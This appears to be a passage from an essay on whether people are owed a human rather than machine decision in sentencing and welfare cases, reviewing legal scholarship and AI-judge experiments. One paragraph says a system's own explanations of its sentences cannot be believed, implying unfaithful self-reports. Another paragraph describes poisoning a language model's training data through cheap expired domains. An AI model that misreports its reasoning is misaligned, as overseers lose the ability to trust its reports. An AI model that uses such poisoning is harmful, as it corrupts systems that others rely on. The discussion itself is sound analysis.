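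A machine's real reasons may, in one respect, be easier to find out than a judge's. Testers can give a sentencing system the same burglary a thousand times, change only the postcode, and see whether the sentence changes. They can't do this with a judge, who would remember the case. A court that cared mainly about hidden influences might do better with a machine, as long as it let independent testers examine it.

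### Acting without giving reasons

Huq is sceptical of the demand for reasons because states already often fail to meet it. Police officers stop people in the street, trial judges rule on objections, and the US Supreme Court declines to hear appeals, usually without giving reasons. Legislatures pass statutes that change people's lives without adequately justifying them, and sometimes without agreeing on what a clause means. Huq thinks that a state that had to justify everything it did could not carry out its basic tasks. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) takes his argument as a reminder that the case for a human decision has to compare machines with human deciders.

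These examples mostly show that officials do not always have to give their reasons, though they may still need to have them. Huq himself notes that American law does not let a police officer stop someone on a "mere hunch", so if the person later complains, a court can ask what the officer was thinking. The burglar could say that the court that imprisons him should have reasons too, even if it sometimes does not state them.

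Huq considers this narrower demand and replies that machine decisions do have reasons, which the designers supplied when they built the system. But most of these are reasons for using the system. If the designers can show that it nearly always agrees with a panel of experienced judges, a court may have an excellent reason to adopt it, but that agreement doesn't explain what the burglar did to deserve two years.

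The reply works better for a system that applies written rules than for one that learns from past sentences. If the designers decided that breaking in at night should add six months, their reason for the rule is also a reason for adding six months to his sentence, and he could have read the rule before he broke in. With a learned system, nobody has to decide how much breaking in at night should add. Training determines the amount, and the designers may never find out what it is.

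Juries are a harder case for anyone who insists on reasons. Stern observes that juries don't explain their verdicts and nobody can test whether they followed the judge's directions, yet the public accepts what they decide. She suggests that automated decisions may trouble people because they lack a "human and moral framework" rather than an explanation. If she is right, jurors need to understand the reasons for and against a conviction, but they don't have to tell anyone what persuaded them.

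### Deciding for the right reasons

The philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) made an argument of this kind about weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), they thought existing objections to autonomous weapons relied too much on faults that engineers might one day fix. They offered two objections of their own in the paper.

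One argument starts from the claim that nobody can write moral judgment down as a set of rules. Even a philosopher who believes in general moral principles will usually admit that applying them takes sensitivity and imagination. If a machine can only follow rules, it cannot exercise this judgment. For example, a list of rules would certainly leave out some of the things that can make a burglary worse. But a language model learns from enormous numbers of examples, as people partly do, rather than from responses written out as rules, so the argument needs more work before it applies to such a model. The argument also seems to show only that the machine will sometimes get things wrong, which doesn't give a burglar whose sentence is right any grounds to object.

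The other objection is more relevant to him. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* summarises it as the claim that even weapons that made moral decisions as well as humans would be impermissible, because they could not act for the right reasons in matters of life and death. On one account that Purves and his co-authors draw on, acting for a reason requires something like a belief that it counts in favour of the action. On another, the reason must strike the person as important when she thinks about what to do. They argue that a machine can meet neither condition. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier, whom moral considerations do not move, and also discuss a soldier with racist motives. Many people would object to sending either soldier to war, even if he killed only lawful targets.

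This might matter in court. Suppose a judge gives the burglar two years because she despises his ethnic group, but two years happens to be the right sentence and she writes impeccable reasons for it. She has still wronged him, and the law can recognise that wrong. Huq notes that American courts may strike down what a state does on racial grounds even when the state could lawfully have done the same thing for another reason.

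But the racist judge acts for a bad reason, whereas the machine, if these philosophers are right, acts for none, which makes it more like the sociopath. Much of our unease about the sociopath comes from wondering what he will do when nobody is watching, and that worry doesn't apply to the sentencing system, because we have supposed it is reliable. Any remaining unease is surely weaker than our objection to the racist. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues on similar grounds that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reasons is preferable to ordinary soldiers, who will probably act for the right ones but might not. A burglar who expected prejudice from the judge could prefer the sentencing system for the same reason.

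Purves and colleagues think their objection gives us a strong reason against letting machines make life-and-death decisions, but one that could be outweighed if machines achieved much better moral results than soldiers. They would even accept that a landmine able to spare civilians might be an improvement on an ordinary landmine, although their objection would apply only to the first.

### The syntax monster

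Ebrahimi Afrouzi's *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024) applies a similar idea to judges. Although he doubted that AI judges must be able to change places with the people they judge, here he argues that AI judges have a defect no advance in technology could cure.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi borrows a character from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a Martian physicist who can predict everything people do from the positions of particles and the forces on them. In a universe where physics fixes the future, the Martian could write out a judge's decision, word for word, before she made it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi adds a "syntax monster", which lives in a universe where it can predict the same text from patterns in earlier texts. He then imagines that people make these creatures judges.

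If the burglar asks the Martian why he has to go to prison, it can only tell him that the particles lay in such a way that a human judge's printer would have produced a two-year sentence. The monster can only talk about patterns in texts. Neither answer even attempts to justify the sentence, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks a defendant who received one could reasonably walk off with a chuckle. His argument, in outline, is this:

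1. In any legal system worth having, a judge must decide on a basis that at least could justify the decision.
2. AI systems reach their outputs through statistical correlations, and perhaps through inferences about causes.
3. Correlations and causes alone cannot justify a demand that someone pay money or go to prison.
4. So an AI judge's decision lacks the required basis, even if every word of it matches a human judge's.

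An economist's forecast doesn't have this problem, because people expect only correlations and causes to justify it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks that better data would make an AI judge more accurate without changing the basis of its decisions. Attaching good reasons afterwards, as Volokh suggests, would not change that basis either. The law often allows several outcomes, and two years and twenty-six months might both be defensible sentences for the burglary. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that one of them is right partly because it came from a process we can defend, and that weighing reasons is easier to defend than correlating texts.

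The point about sentencing is a good one, but the argument depends on the second premise, which is doubtful. A system trained to predict what judges write might become good at this by representing legal rules and applying them to the facts. Engineers also train some recent models by rewarding answers that pass a check, such as computer code that runs correctly, even if no person would have written them. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's claim that all such systems merely predict what people would regard as correct is therefore too simple.

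He considers the objection that a judge's reasoning also comes from processes with no reasons in them, namely the activity of her brain cells. He replies that brain cells are comparable to a computer's circuits, and that conscious reasoning is something more than the cells, whereas an algorithm is nothing more than the circuits. But his opponents think a complicated enough algorithm could give rise to something similar to reasoning. He needs an argument against this view, but he mostly appeals to what he takes to be a consensus.

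He also sets a very low standard for human judges, to avoid the charge of idealizing them. A judge who mechanically applies a rule meets it, because a rule is at least the kind of thing that can justify a decision. In a footnote, he says that even a tyrant's whim meets it. A burglar imprisoned on a whim would therefore have something that a burglar sentenced by a careful and consistent machine would not, and it is hard to see why the first burglar should value it.

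The low standard also creates a loophole. Ebrahimi Afrouzi allows traffic lights and breathalyzers because they make no demands themselves. The law demands that drivers stop when the light is red, and the light merely features in that demand. But a legislature could require by statute that burglars serve whatever term the system calculates. An official who read out the system's figure would then be applying a rule, and the system would merely feature in the law. The argument doesn't show what, if anything, would be wrong with such a statute.

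Ebrahimi Afrouzi worries most about the objection from juries, since a jury as a whole may have no shared rationale. He suggests that jurors decide only questions of fact, for which correlations are good enough, or that each juror at least votes for a reason. He isn't sure either reply works, and accepts that he may have to limit his argument to trials without a jury.

### Somebody to answer for the sentence

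Tasioulas thinks that even if engineers solved all these problems, and the system's printed reasons were the ones that produced the sentence, the burglar would still have no one answerable to him. A judge commits herself to following the law, to deciding cases by it, and to this sentence as the one it supports. The burglar can hold her responsible for doing these things because she can step back and ask whether she should do them. A machine, in Tasioulas's view, makes no commitments. This argument does not depend on how the judge feels, unlike Susienka's demand that someone bear the moral weight of a decision.

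Tasioulas believes answerability has value even for someone who thinks the decision is wrong. He mentions offenders who told the psychologist Mandeep Dhami that they would prefer a human judge to an algorithm, even knowing the judge might make more mistakes. Dhami disagrees with them, but Tasioulas finds some wisdom in their preference. Volokh, by contrast, regards a judge's oath and sense of responsibility as means of getting fair and sound results, so he would give them up for a machine that got better results more cheaply.

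One could reply to Tasioulas that an institution can answer for its machines as it does for its staff, just as a hospital apologises and pays compensation when a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug. Tasioulas agrees that people remain responsible for designing a sentencing system and deciding to use it. But he says that they answer for the system to everyone it affects, as a group, and that they often did not expect its particular decisions. A judge, by contrast, answers to an individual burglar for that burglar's two-year sentence.

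In practice, this may make little difference. The burglar cannot cross-examine the judge about his sentence, and in many countries he cannot sue her over it either. She gives her reasons, and if he thinks they are bad, he can appeal to other judges. A court service could set up nearly all of this process for sentences given by a machine, and could appoint an official to defend them on appeal.

The official would have to know why the burglar got two years, though. A hospital can ask the nurse what she was thinking, but after the experiments of 2025 the court service should not simply believe its system's explanation of the sentence. The official might instead review the whole case and satisfy herself that two years is right. She could then answer for the sentence, but only because a person had now judged the case, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi points out that such a review makes the machine's decision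 redundant. If she signed without reviewing the case, the burglar could blame her, but she would not really have made the decision.

AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) treats accountability as explaining how and why the state acted. Since chatbots can now simulate reasoning, it argues, the law should in many cases require human reasoners to explain a decision in response to arguments against it.

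Perhaps a machine could one day answer for itself. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots would need to respond appropriately to blame, because they are certain to make mistakes. A sentencing system could likewise respond to the burglar's complaint by finding the error and shortening his sentence. That would be valuable, but when he blames a judge, he may also want her to admit that she wronged him, and a system can correct its output without making such an admission.

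Like recognition, answerability seems most valuable where the state condemns someone. Even if his sentence is correct, the burglar can ask the people locking him up why they are doing it, and it would be strange if none of them had considered the question. Few taxpayers feel the same need for a person to answer them when a computer correctly works out what they owe.

In the abstract of his chapter, Tasioulas writes that these considerations do not show that AI can never properly replace a judge. He would weigh them against gains such as speed and consistency for each proposal, and he expects the answer to vary with the area of law, the values at stake and the money available. A burglar who would otherwise spend a year in jail waiting for a judge might reasonably accept a machine's sentence now, while a defendant who faces life in prison might reasonably wait.

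## The case for the best decision, whoever makes it

A burglar who accepts a machine's sentence to avoid a year in jail cares more about what happens to him than about who decides it. Huq thinks the law should usually take the same attitude. He argues that people have no general right to have a person do a job that a machine can do, but they can demand that the machine do it well.

He limits this claim to decisions that governments make in large numbers and have enough past data to make predictions about, such as who qualifies for welfare or who would reoffend on bail. This excludes many trials. He also sets aside decisions by private companies, partly because the state can take away people's liberty or income, so the case for a human decision should be strongest for state decisions.

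### From accuracy to a better machine

Huq considers four possible grounds for a right to a human decision: the accuracy of decisions across the population, the interests of the person affected, the way the state reaches its decisions, and the effects on society as a whole. He doubts that the interest in taking part requires a human decider, and he thinks that machines can have reasons and individualized evidence and that officials often lack both. He bases his own alternative mainly on his discussion of accuracy.

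American law does not give someone whom a housing office wrongly refused a right to a correct decision. Courts ask whether a procedure keeps the risk of error acceptably low over many cases, and the Supreme Court has not settled whether even a convicted prisoner has a constitutional right to release simply because he is innocent. If a right to accuracy is only a right to a procedure that seldom errs, it will often favour machines. Huq cites a study of people charged with domestic violence, which found that replacing judges with a machine could cut the share of repeat offenders among those released from 20 per cent to 10 per cent. He is more cautious about similar findings on bail in general, because the benefit depends on what the rest of the criminal justice system does with better predictions. Some critics doubt that anyone can predict whether an individual will be violent.

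Huq admits that many of the programs governments now use are highly flawed, but asks whether their flaws are easier to find and correct than those of officials. If a program undervalues applications from women, engineers can correct it for every later applicant, but if forty officials do the same, their office has to notice and change each one's habits. Huq worries that a right to a human decision would leave a bad program in place for everyone who did not use the right.

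A program is harder to correct when its mistakes fall mostly on one group. Suppose a risk score means the same thing for every race, so that in each group, three in ten of the people it rates as 30 per cent likely to reoffend do so. If one group has a higher recorded rate of reoffending, the score will usually also mark a larger share of that group's harmless members as dangerous. Engineers can even out those mistakes, but then the score no longer means the same thing for every race. Huq says that human deciders face the same problem and make more mistakes. That may be true, but somebody has to choose which inequality to accept, and he thinks machines cannot make moral choices of that kind. His alternative therefore still depends on the judgment of the people who design the system.

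Statisticians call a score "calibrated" when its percentages come true in this way. Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision requires more than that. The machine must not rely on flawed data, and it must meet "common standards of industry performance" and respect due process, privacy and equality. The industry standard is the weakest of these requirements, because a program that confuses people who share a name would meet it if every company that sells background checks made the same mistake. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the other requirements, and Huq says that someone still needs to spell out what they mean for an algorithm. Due process might well require some way for an applicant to get a mistake corrected.

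### Review as "undue process"

Huq thinks the compromise of letting a machine decide and having a person correct its mistakes could leave people worse off. The American judge Henry Friendly had observed that every extra safeguard uses up limited resources, so at some point adding one is no longer worth the resources. Huq adds that a safeguard can also cause mistakes, because a reviewer who can overturn the machine's errors can also overturn its correct decisions. He calls such a safeguard "undue process", a term he takes from the legal scholar Adam Samaha.

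Huq's evidence comes mostly from criminal justice, where officers can often override a statistical estimate of how likely someone is to reoffend. A 2018 study of probation officers found that their overrides made the predictions less accurate overall, and a 2016 study of a tool for people under federal supervision found much the same. A 2005 review of research on sex offenders found that statistical predictions were the most accurate available. He concludes that human review seems generally to increase the number of errors.

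These studies are good evidence against letting officials adjust a forecast because a case feels different to them, but weaker evidence against an appeal like Catherine Taylor's. The official who helped her checked whether the criminal record was hers, rather than making a rival forecast. Huq cites no study of how well people correct mistakes of that kind, and they might do it much better than they predict crime.

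His other example is federal sentencing. American judges used to have to follow guidelines that worked like a simple algorithm. The seriousness of the crime and the offender's record largely determined the range of sentences. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. The legal scholar Crystal Yang found that differences between judges then doubled, so that a defendant could get a sentence six months longer only because his case went to a harsh judge. She also found that racial disparities increased, even after she controlled for differences between offenders and their crimes. Huq sees this as a case of adding human review to an algorithm, with dismaying results.

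But after *Booker*, a judge could depart from the guidelines in either direction, whether or not the defendant asked. If only the person affected can ask for a review, and the reviewer can only improve her position, she cannot end up worse off. The example is also about consistency, which is different from accuracy. Huq concedes that disparities alone do not show that a system is flawed, because we cannot say which differences are unwarranted without an idea of why we punish. The old guidelines treated a gram of crack cocaine like a hundred grams of powder. In *Kimbrough v. United States* (2007), the Supreme Court let judges give shorter sentences if they thought this ratio too harsh. Only some judges did, which made sentencing less consistent but arguably fairer than if every judge had been too severe. The racial disparities are much harder to defend, since nobody should get a longer sentence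 because of his race.

Huq then considers a narrower right to appeal, limited to people the machine refused, or to those it refused by a small margin. Alongside the Catherine Taylors, who deserve to win, he imagines some "Elizabeth Taylors", whom the machine correctly refused but who appeal anyway. He sees no reason to expect that only deserving people will appeal, and suspects that who appeals will depend more on money, education and social class than on who deserves to win. The reviewer will hear a mixture of true and false stories and will have no easy way to tell them apart. When an Elizabeth wins, someone else is harmed. In a bail case the harm may be a violent crime, and in a welfare case it may be the loss of money that a needy family would have received.

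He also thinks that many appeals could achieve nothing. If the law lists the facts that decide who gets a benefit, and the machine has considered all of them, an applicant cannot change the result by describing something else about her life. This is a fair point about applicants who want an exception, but not about Taylor, whose file was wrong about something the rules treated as relevant. If appeals keep revealing a fact that the program ignores, Huq would rather have the program consider it, which would help people who never appeal. He would look for such faults by examining the program's code and testing how it behaves. An office could do this and hear appeals as well, and he accepts that appeals might help find these faults.

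### An invented example

Sensible review can still increase the number of mistakes, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a benefit and 7,000 are eligible. The machine wrongly refuses 280 of the eligible people and wrongly accepts 180 of the 3,000 who are ineligible. It makes 460 mistakes, so it is right about 95 per cent of the time.

The office now lets anyone the machine refused appeal to an official. Of the 280 people wrongly refused, half (140) appeal, and 80 per cent of those (112) win. Of the 2,820 people correctly refused, 30 per cent (846) appeal, and 15 per cent of those (about 127) win.

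| | Machine alone | Machine with appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible people refused | 280 | 168 |
| Ineligible people accepted | 180 | 307 |
| All mistakes | 460 | 475 |

The officials in this example decide 84 per cent of the appeals correctly, and eligible people are more likely than ineligible ones both to appeal and to win. The total number of errors still rises, because the machine wrongly refused so few people that ineligible appellants outnumber eligible ones by six to one.

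However, 112 fewer eligible people go without the benefit. If a wrongful refusal is *w* times as bad as a wrongful acceptance, the appeals prevent harm worth 112*w* and cause harm worth 127. Leaving aside the cost of the hearings, the appeals are worthwhile if *w* is more than 127/112, or about 1.13. For a benefit that people need for food or rent, most of us would put *w* far higher.

The rise in total mistakes also depends on small differences. It would disappear if officials let through 13 per cent of the undeserving appellants instead of 15, or if the office explained its refusals well enough that 60 per cent of the wrongly refused people appealed instead of half. So an office can't conclude from this example that review usually makes things worse. It has to find out, because the answer depends on who appeals as well as on how good the officials are.

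Huq could reply that the office has held 986 hearings to help 112 people, or about nine for each person helped. It has done nothing for the 140 wrongly refused people who never appealed. If the same money could improve the machine enough to prevent most wrongful refusals, it would be better spent that way.

His argument is even stronger if the office has a fixed number of homes to give out. Suppose the 239 successful appellants take homes that would have gone to a typical group of 239 people the machine had accepted, about 233 of whom were eligible. The appeals would then house 112 eligible people and displace about 233, leaving about 121 fewer eligible people with homes. Those who lose out will probably never know that an appeal was the reason.

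### What each applicant is owed

A count of all mistakes treats each one as equally bad, but the law does not always do that. Huq points out that a mistake is not necessarily a wrong. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, not certainty, so we accept that they will convict some innocent people. But the same rule shows that reducing the number of mistakes is not our only aim. Courts could perhaps make fewer mistakes by lowering the standard of proof and convicting more of the guilty. They keep it high partly because, as Justice John Harlan explained in a 1970 case, convicting an innocent man is far worse than letting a guilty one go free.

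Huq could accept this and count some mistakes as worse than others. He would still judge procedures by their results, and would support human review wherever it produced a better mix of mistakes. The harder question is whether an applicant has a claim to human review that does not depend on those results.

Before anyone applies, all the eligible applicants have reason to want the procedure that gives them the best chance. But suppose a machine has refused one of them because of a stranger's criminal record, and she has the documents to show it. Telling her that the system rarely makes mistakes doesn't answer her, because she wants the office to stop relying on something false, whatever the system's overall record. Huq says the most pertinent question about Taylor is whether a flawed system classified her, not whether it made a mistake in her case. Huq's point would be a good defence if she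 were blaming the office for the original mistake, but it is no reason to refuse to correct it.

The office cannot know which complaints are justified until it has checked them, so a right to correction must include a right to a check. Applicants like Elizabeth will ask for one too. But the check need not involve a person, since a more careful program might catch more false matches than an official would. An applicant has a strong claim to have a mistake corrected, but on this argument she has a claim to a human reviewer only where the correction requires a person.

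The total number of mistakes also doesn't show whether they are spread over many people or fall repeatedly on the same few. An applicant whom one official misjudges may have better luck with another, but if every office uses the same program and the same faulty data, she may get the same wrong answer wherever she applies. A machine that was more accurate overall could therefore still treat some people unfairly, which is a reason to let them have their cases decided another way. An official could do this, although a different program might serve as well.

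### Sparing people an official

Huq argues that machines, besides making fewer mistakes, may protect people's dignity. An applicant for welfare has to let a powerful stranger examine her failings and rank her, perhaps in a few minutes. The official may be prejudiced against people like her or may just dislike her, and having a person decide makes her case somewhat public. An impersonal machine might spare her most of this. He mentions Woebot, a therapy program that some people found easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged, and dating apps, which let people look for a partner without involving their friends and family.

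The people in these examples chose the machine and could stop using it. An applicant who must describe her debts to a program before she can get money for food does not have that choice, and the program may keep a more complete record of what she said than an official would. Huq offers the examples only as suggestions, but he is right that we cannot assume a human decision always respects dignity more.

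His point counts against banning machine decisions, but not against letting the applicant choose. An office could offer both an official and a machine, as long as it could afford both and neither made much worse decisions than the other.

### Power

Some people fear what machine decisions will do to society, even if each decision is fair. Machines make it easier for a state to use its power, so the state may use that power more often. Huq gives the example of armed drones, which a state might send out less often if a person had to take part in each attack. Machine learning also needs large amounts of data and computing power, so it may strengthen governments and large companies that already have too much influence. And a machine needs a precise goal, whereas people can leave the law's aims partly open and adapt the law as circumstances change.

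Huq sympathizes with these worries but thinks an individual right is a poor response. The people who held the right would be scattered, and many would depend on the institutions they had to resist. He points out that Americans accused of crimes have gained many procedural rights over the past half-century, but the state has often found other ways to put pressure on them. Internet users have rights over their data but give it away for very little. He would rather break up concentrations of power directly, share out the gains from machine learning, and audit the machines. If the law needs room to change, the state can provide it outside decisions about particular people.

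He is probably right that people cannot restrain a powerful state one appeal at a time. If we want fewer drone strikes, a rule requiring a human decision for every strike would do more than a right that each target would have to find a way to claim. But he compares a right that already exists in some countries with reforms that may never happen. People who compare real machines with ideal judges make a similar mistake. An applicant may reasonably want the modest protection of an appeal until somebody breaks up the companies that sell background checks.

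### Rights to a machine, and rights to a person who helps

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, also rejects a right to a human decision. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, Coglianese (2021) cites figures on the judges who decide American disability claims. Among the fifteen busiest in one office, some granted fewer than 10 per cent of claims and others more than 90 per cent. Unless their cases were very different, an applicant's chances must have depended heavily on the judge. Coglianese is not troubled that officials could not explain each step of an algorithm's working. An inspector who fines a company for storing food too warm has to show that his thermometer is accurate, but does not have to explain how it works.

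He does think an automated state could become unfeeling. He suggests "a right to human empathy" in place of a right to a human decision. Agencies that decide by machine would have to give people someone to talk to when the decision matters greatly to them. According to one study he cites, American federal employees spend only 2 per cent of their time communicating with people outside their agencies. Machines could free them from much of their paperwork, so agencies might have the staff to offer these conversations.

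This proposal would give people some of what they want from an official without making them accept an official's inconsistency. But it doesn't specify what the sympathetic official can do. If the official can only listen, an applicant whose file wrongly includes a stranger's criminal record will get sympathy but still be denied a home. If the official can correct the file or change the decision, the proposal amounts to human review, with the risk that the official will believe the wrong people. Coglianese's phrase "supplemental engagement and assistance" could mean either.

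In his later essay for The Regulatory Review, he predicts that calls for a right to a human decision may fade and that people may one day demand a right to machine decisions instead. He notes that some people now wait years for an official to decide their case. He reports that eBay customers who settle a dispute through the site's automated system are more likely to come back than customers who never had a dispute.

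Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, argues in *Automation Rights* (2024) that where AI does better than people, the law should let people demand it, require institutions to use it and sometimes forbid human intervention. She finds it odd that the law insists on a human most firmly when the stakes are highest. In aviation, the law can instead require automation. Aircraft may fly with only a thousand feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on.

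Aircraft are an easy case because everyone on board agrees about what counts as success. Lobel's best example for decisions about people is the clearing of criminal records. Many Americans have a legal right to clear theirs but have to apply for it. She endorses Colleen Chien's proposal to move that burden from the individual to the state and its computers. A program that did this would reach people who never ask, whom appeals always miss.

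Her example from child protection supports her less well. A study found that algorithmic tools made caseworkers better at their job and reduced the risk of intrusive investigations. That is a reason to give caseworkers such tools, but not to remove the caseworkers. Lobel herself says that a fair comparison between people and machines has to consider more than their current performance. It should also consider, for example, how easily we can trace the failures of each and who is liable for them. A machine could make fewer mistakes than an official and still be the worse choice by this standard. Forbidding anyone to intervene would require especially good evidence, since it would prevent an official from correcting a mistake she could plainly see.

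One can criticise the existing right without sharing Lobel's enthusiasm. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, the Oxford law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl considers the aims proposed for Article 22 of the GDPR, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts". He still wants the law to protect human agency, but by other means. Engineers say there is a "human in the loop" when a person takes part in each decision. Adams-Prassl would also involve people "before, after, and above the loop" and give them more ways to shape and contest automated decisions. Involvement after the decision could be very close to an appeal, depending on how it worked.

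### Language models and federal judges

In 2020, Huq excluded machines from ethical judgments because he thought they were incapable of making them and would remain so for the foreseeable future. He also found it hard to see how a machine could judge a difficult legal case. Language models can read a case file and write a judgment, and researchers have since compared them with real judges.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with an experiment that earlier researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. Participants decided an appeal in a war crimes case. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary of the study, traces it to a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The case file varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and in whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly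 affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved like the model. Posner and Saran tried to prompt GPT-4o into deciding more like the judges, but failed.

They later tested GPT-5 against 61 federal judges, using a case about a passenger hurt while a friend was giving him a lift. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes how they varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law supplied a strict rule or a looser standard. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report of an April 2026 lecture by Eric Posner.

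These results suggest that Huq placed the technical limit too low. The models applied law to unfamiliar facts without a large set of past outcomes to learn from, which is much of what courts do. Someone who accepts his argument about welfare offices now has some reason to extend it to cases he left to judges. Newer models have already replaced both of those tested.

But the researchers could give GPT-5 a perfect score in the car accident case only because they had a correct answer to compare its decisions with. Sentencing may have no such answer, so the score is weak evidence of how well a machine would sentence people. The experiments show that language models can apply settled law, but not that they can make the ethical judgments Huq was most concerned about.

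Posner does not take the results as a reason to replace judges. In his lecture he suggested that the models' consistency might be a weakness, since law students are rigid in the same way, and asked whether anyone would want law students as judges. People may well want a judge who can tell when a rule has produced an absurd result, but neither experiment shows that the judges departed from the law for good reasons. A war criminal's legal argument is no better because the file makes him likeable. An unlikeable defendant with the same argument would have good reason to prefer the machine, so on this point the experiments support Huq's position.

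A court would also have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the model. At a Harvard Law School discussion of whether ChatGPT could replace judges, one speaker described Google research which found that someone could plant a falsehood in a language model's training data by spending as little as $60 on expired web domains and filling them with false material. Huq requires that a well-calibrated machine not rely on flawed data, which is much harder to check for a model trained on a large part of the internet than for a program that uses twenty facts about each applicant.

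Posner's preference is clearest in cases where the arguments are almost evenly balanced. "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it," the University of Chicago Law School quotes him as saying. If both results are equally good, wanting the best decision gives us no reason to prefer a human or a machine, except perhaps that one is quicker or cheaper. Posner wants someone he can argue with afterwards, and a more accurate machine would not give him that.

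## Do people feel more respected by a human decider?

Posner wants somebody he can argue with, and the offenders who told Mandeep Dhami they would prefer a human judge seem to want something similar. But Huq suspects that this preference is mostly habit and that a machine might spare people some humiliation. These are partly claims about how people feel, and psychologists and lawyers have run relevant experiments.

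### Accepting a decision after losing

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) summarises research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others on why people accept decisions that go against them. Litigants who think a court treated them fairly are more likely to recognise its authority and accept its ruling, and they are more likely to think it fair if they had a chance to speak. They value that chance partly because they hope to change the result. But people can also think a procedure fair when their words had little influence, because the chance to speak acknowledges them as members of the community. The effect depends on feeling heard, so it weakens if they suspect the hearing was a sham.

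This supports Michelman's view that taking part can matter to someone who loses anyway. It might also give governments a practical reason to provide a human listener, if feeling heard makes people more likely to obey the law. The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep challenged that idea in 2017 and again in 2020. Surveys had linked fair treatment, usually by the police, with obedience to the law, but Nagin and Telep, in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, still saw a lack of evidence that fair treatment causes obedience. Someone who grew up trusting the police, for example, may for that reason both remember an officer as polite and obey the law. In that case, a more polite officer would not have changed her behaviour.

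*Procedural justice and legal compliance* reports encouraging evidence that training can change officers' attitudes and that some kinds of community policing improve citizens' opinions of the police, but the conclusion about crime stayed much the same. A housing office therefore can't assume that having an official listen to tenants will make them follow the rules. This weakens one instrumental argument for a human decision, but not the view that the office should listen whether or not tenants behave better afterwards.

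### "Reducing a human being to a percentage"

Tyler's research was about human authorities, but Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, asked how people react when a computer decides. They invented cases in which a computer refused someone a loan or a promotion, denied a driver the cheapest insurance, removed a passenger from an overbooked flight or froze a bank account. Nineteen people talked through fifteen of these cases at a laboratory in a small British city. The researchers then had 325 people rate a selection of the cases online, and another 65 compare different explanations of the same decision.

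Several participants in the laboratory disliked that no person was involved. One called an automated refusal of a promotion impersonal, and another felt there was no "sense of negotiation". The remark in the title came from a single participant, who also complained that the decision ignored the man's actual ability and success. This objection to being treated as a statistic would apply equally to a human manager who relied on the same percentage.

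Participants were more willing to accept a refusal that depended on something the person had done or could change. One approved of a computer's decision to refuse a loan because it included how much more income the applicant would have needed. Another objected to judging people by their birthplace or gender, since nobody chooses these. These reactions fit the earlier argument about the housing authority that fines a tenant based on an average, when the tenant could have done nothing to avoid the fine.

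The experiment cannot show whether a human decider would have helped, because a computer made every decision. The researchers also left out questions about interactional justice, psychologists' term for whether deciders treat people with dignity and respect. Early participants had found some of these questions hard to interpret, partly because the questions seemed to make sense only for a human decider. One person in the laboratory had similar trouble judging fairness, and said you can't really judge a computer that just does what it is told.

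### John Smith before a judge and an algorithm

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia compared human and algorithmic deciders. In September 2020 they gave 1,710 Americans, chosen to resemble the national population, a short story about a man called John Smith. Depending on the version, he was seeking a refund for a camera with a smudged lens, seeking bail on a drugs charge, or awaiting sentence for a bank robbery in which a frightened cashier had died of a heart attack. The decision went against him in every version. The researchers randomly varied whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decider had reached the result. They described both kinds of decider as highly competent.

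Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, and rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human on average. A hearing raised ratings by about 0.30, and so did an understandable decision. In March 2021 the researchers repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story. Participants rated the algorithm 0.58 points lower than the human, and a hearing and an understandable decision each added almost 0.30.

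The average ratings for the second experiment, worked out from the published estimates, show how much a hearing helped:

| | No hearing | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 4.59 | 4.95 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 |

A hearing before the algorithm raised its rating among participants, even though John would only be speaking to a computer that transcribed his words for it. But a hearing before a judge also raised the judge's rating, so the difference between them did not shrink. An algorithm that gave John both a hearing and an understandable decision would score about the same as a judge who gave him neither, which the researchers call "algorithmic offsetting". This does not show that people regard the two hearings as equally good, but it would matter in practice if a court could afford to give everyone a hearing before a machine but not before a judge.

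The researchers also asked participants how accurate and thorough the decider was, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he had a good chance to speak. They estimated that beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29 per cent of the gap in fairness ratings and beliefs about thoroughness for 27 per cent, but beliefs about understanding for only 12 per cent and about the chance to speak for 2 per cent.

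These estimates suggest that many participants never accepted that the algorithm was as accurate as the judge. The story said that both could predict "to a very high degree of accuracy", but people still thought the algorithm less accurate. Part of their objection might therefore disappear if they came to see machines as more accurate. But the estimates depend on a strong assumption that nobody can check. It would fail if, for example, people called robot judges inaccurate because they already disliked them.

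Much of the gap is also unexplained. Participants were not asked whether the court had treated John with respect, so if some simply found it insulting for a machine to judge him, that reaction would probably be part of the unexplained gap.

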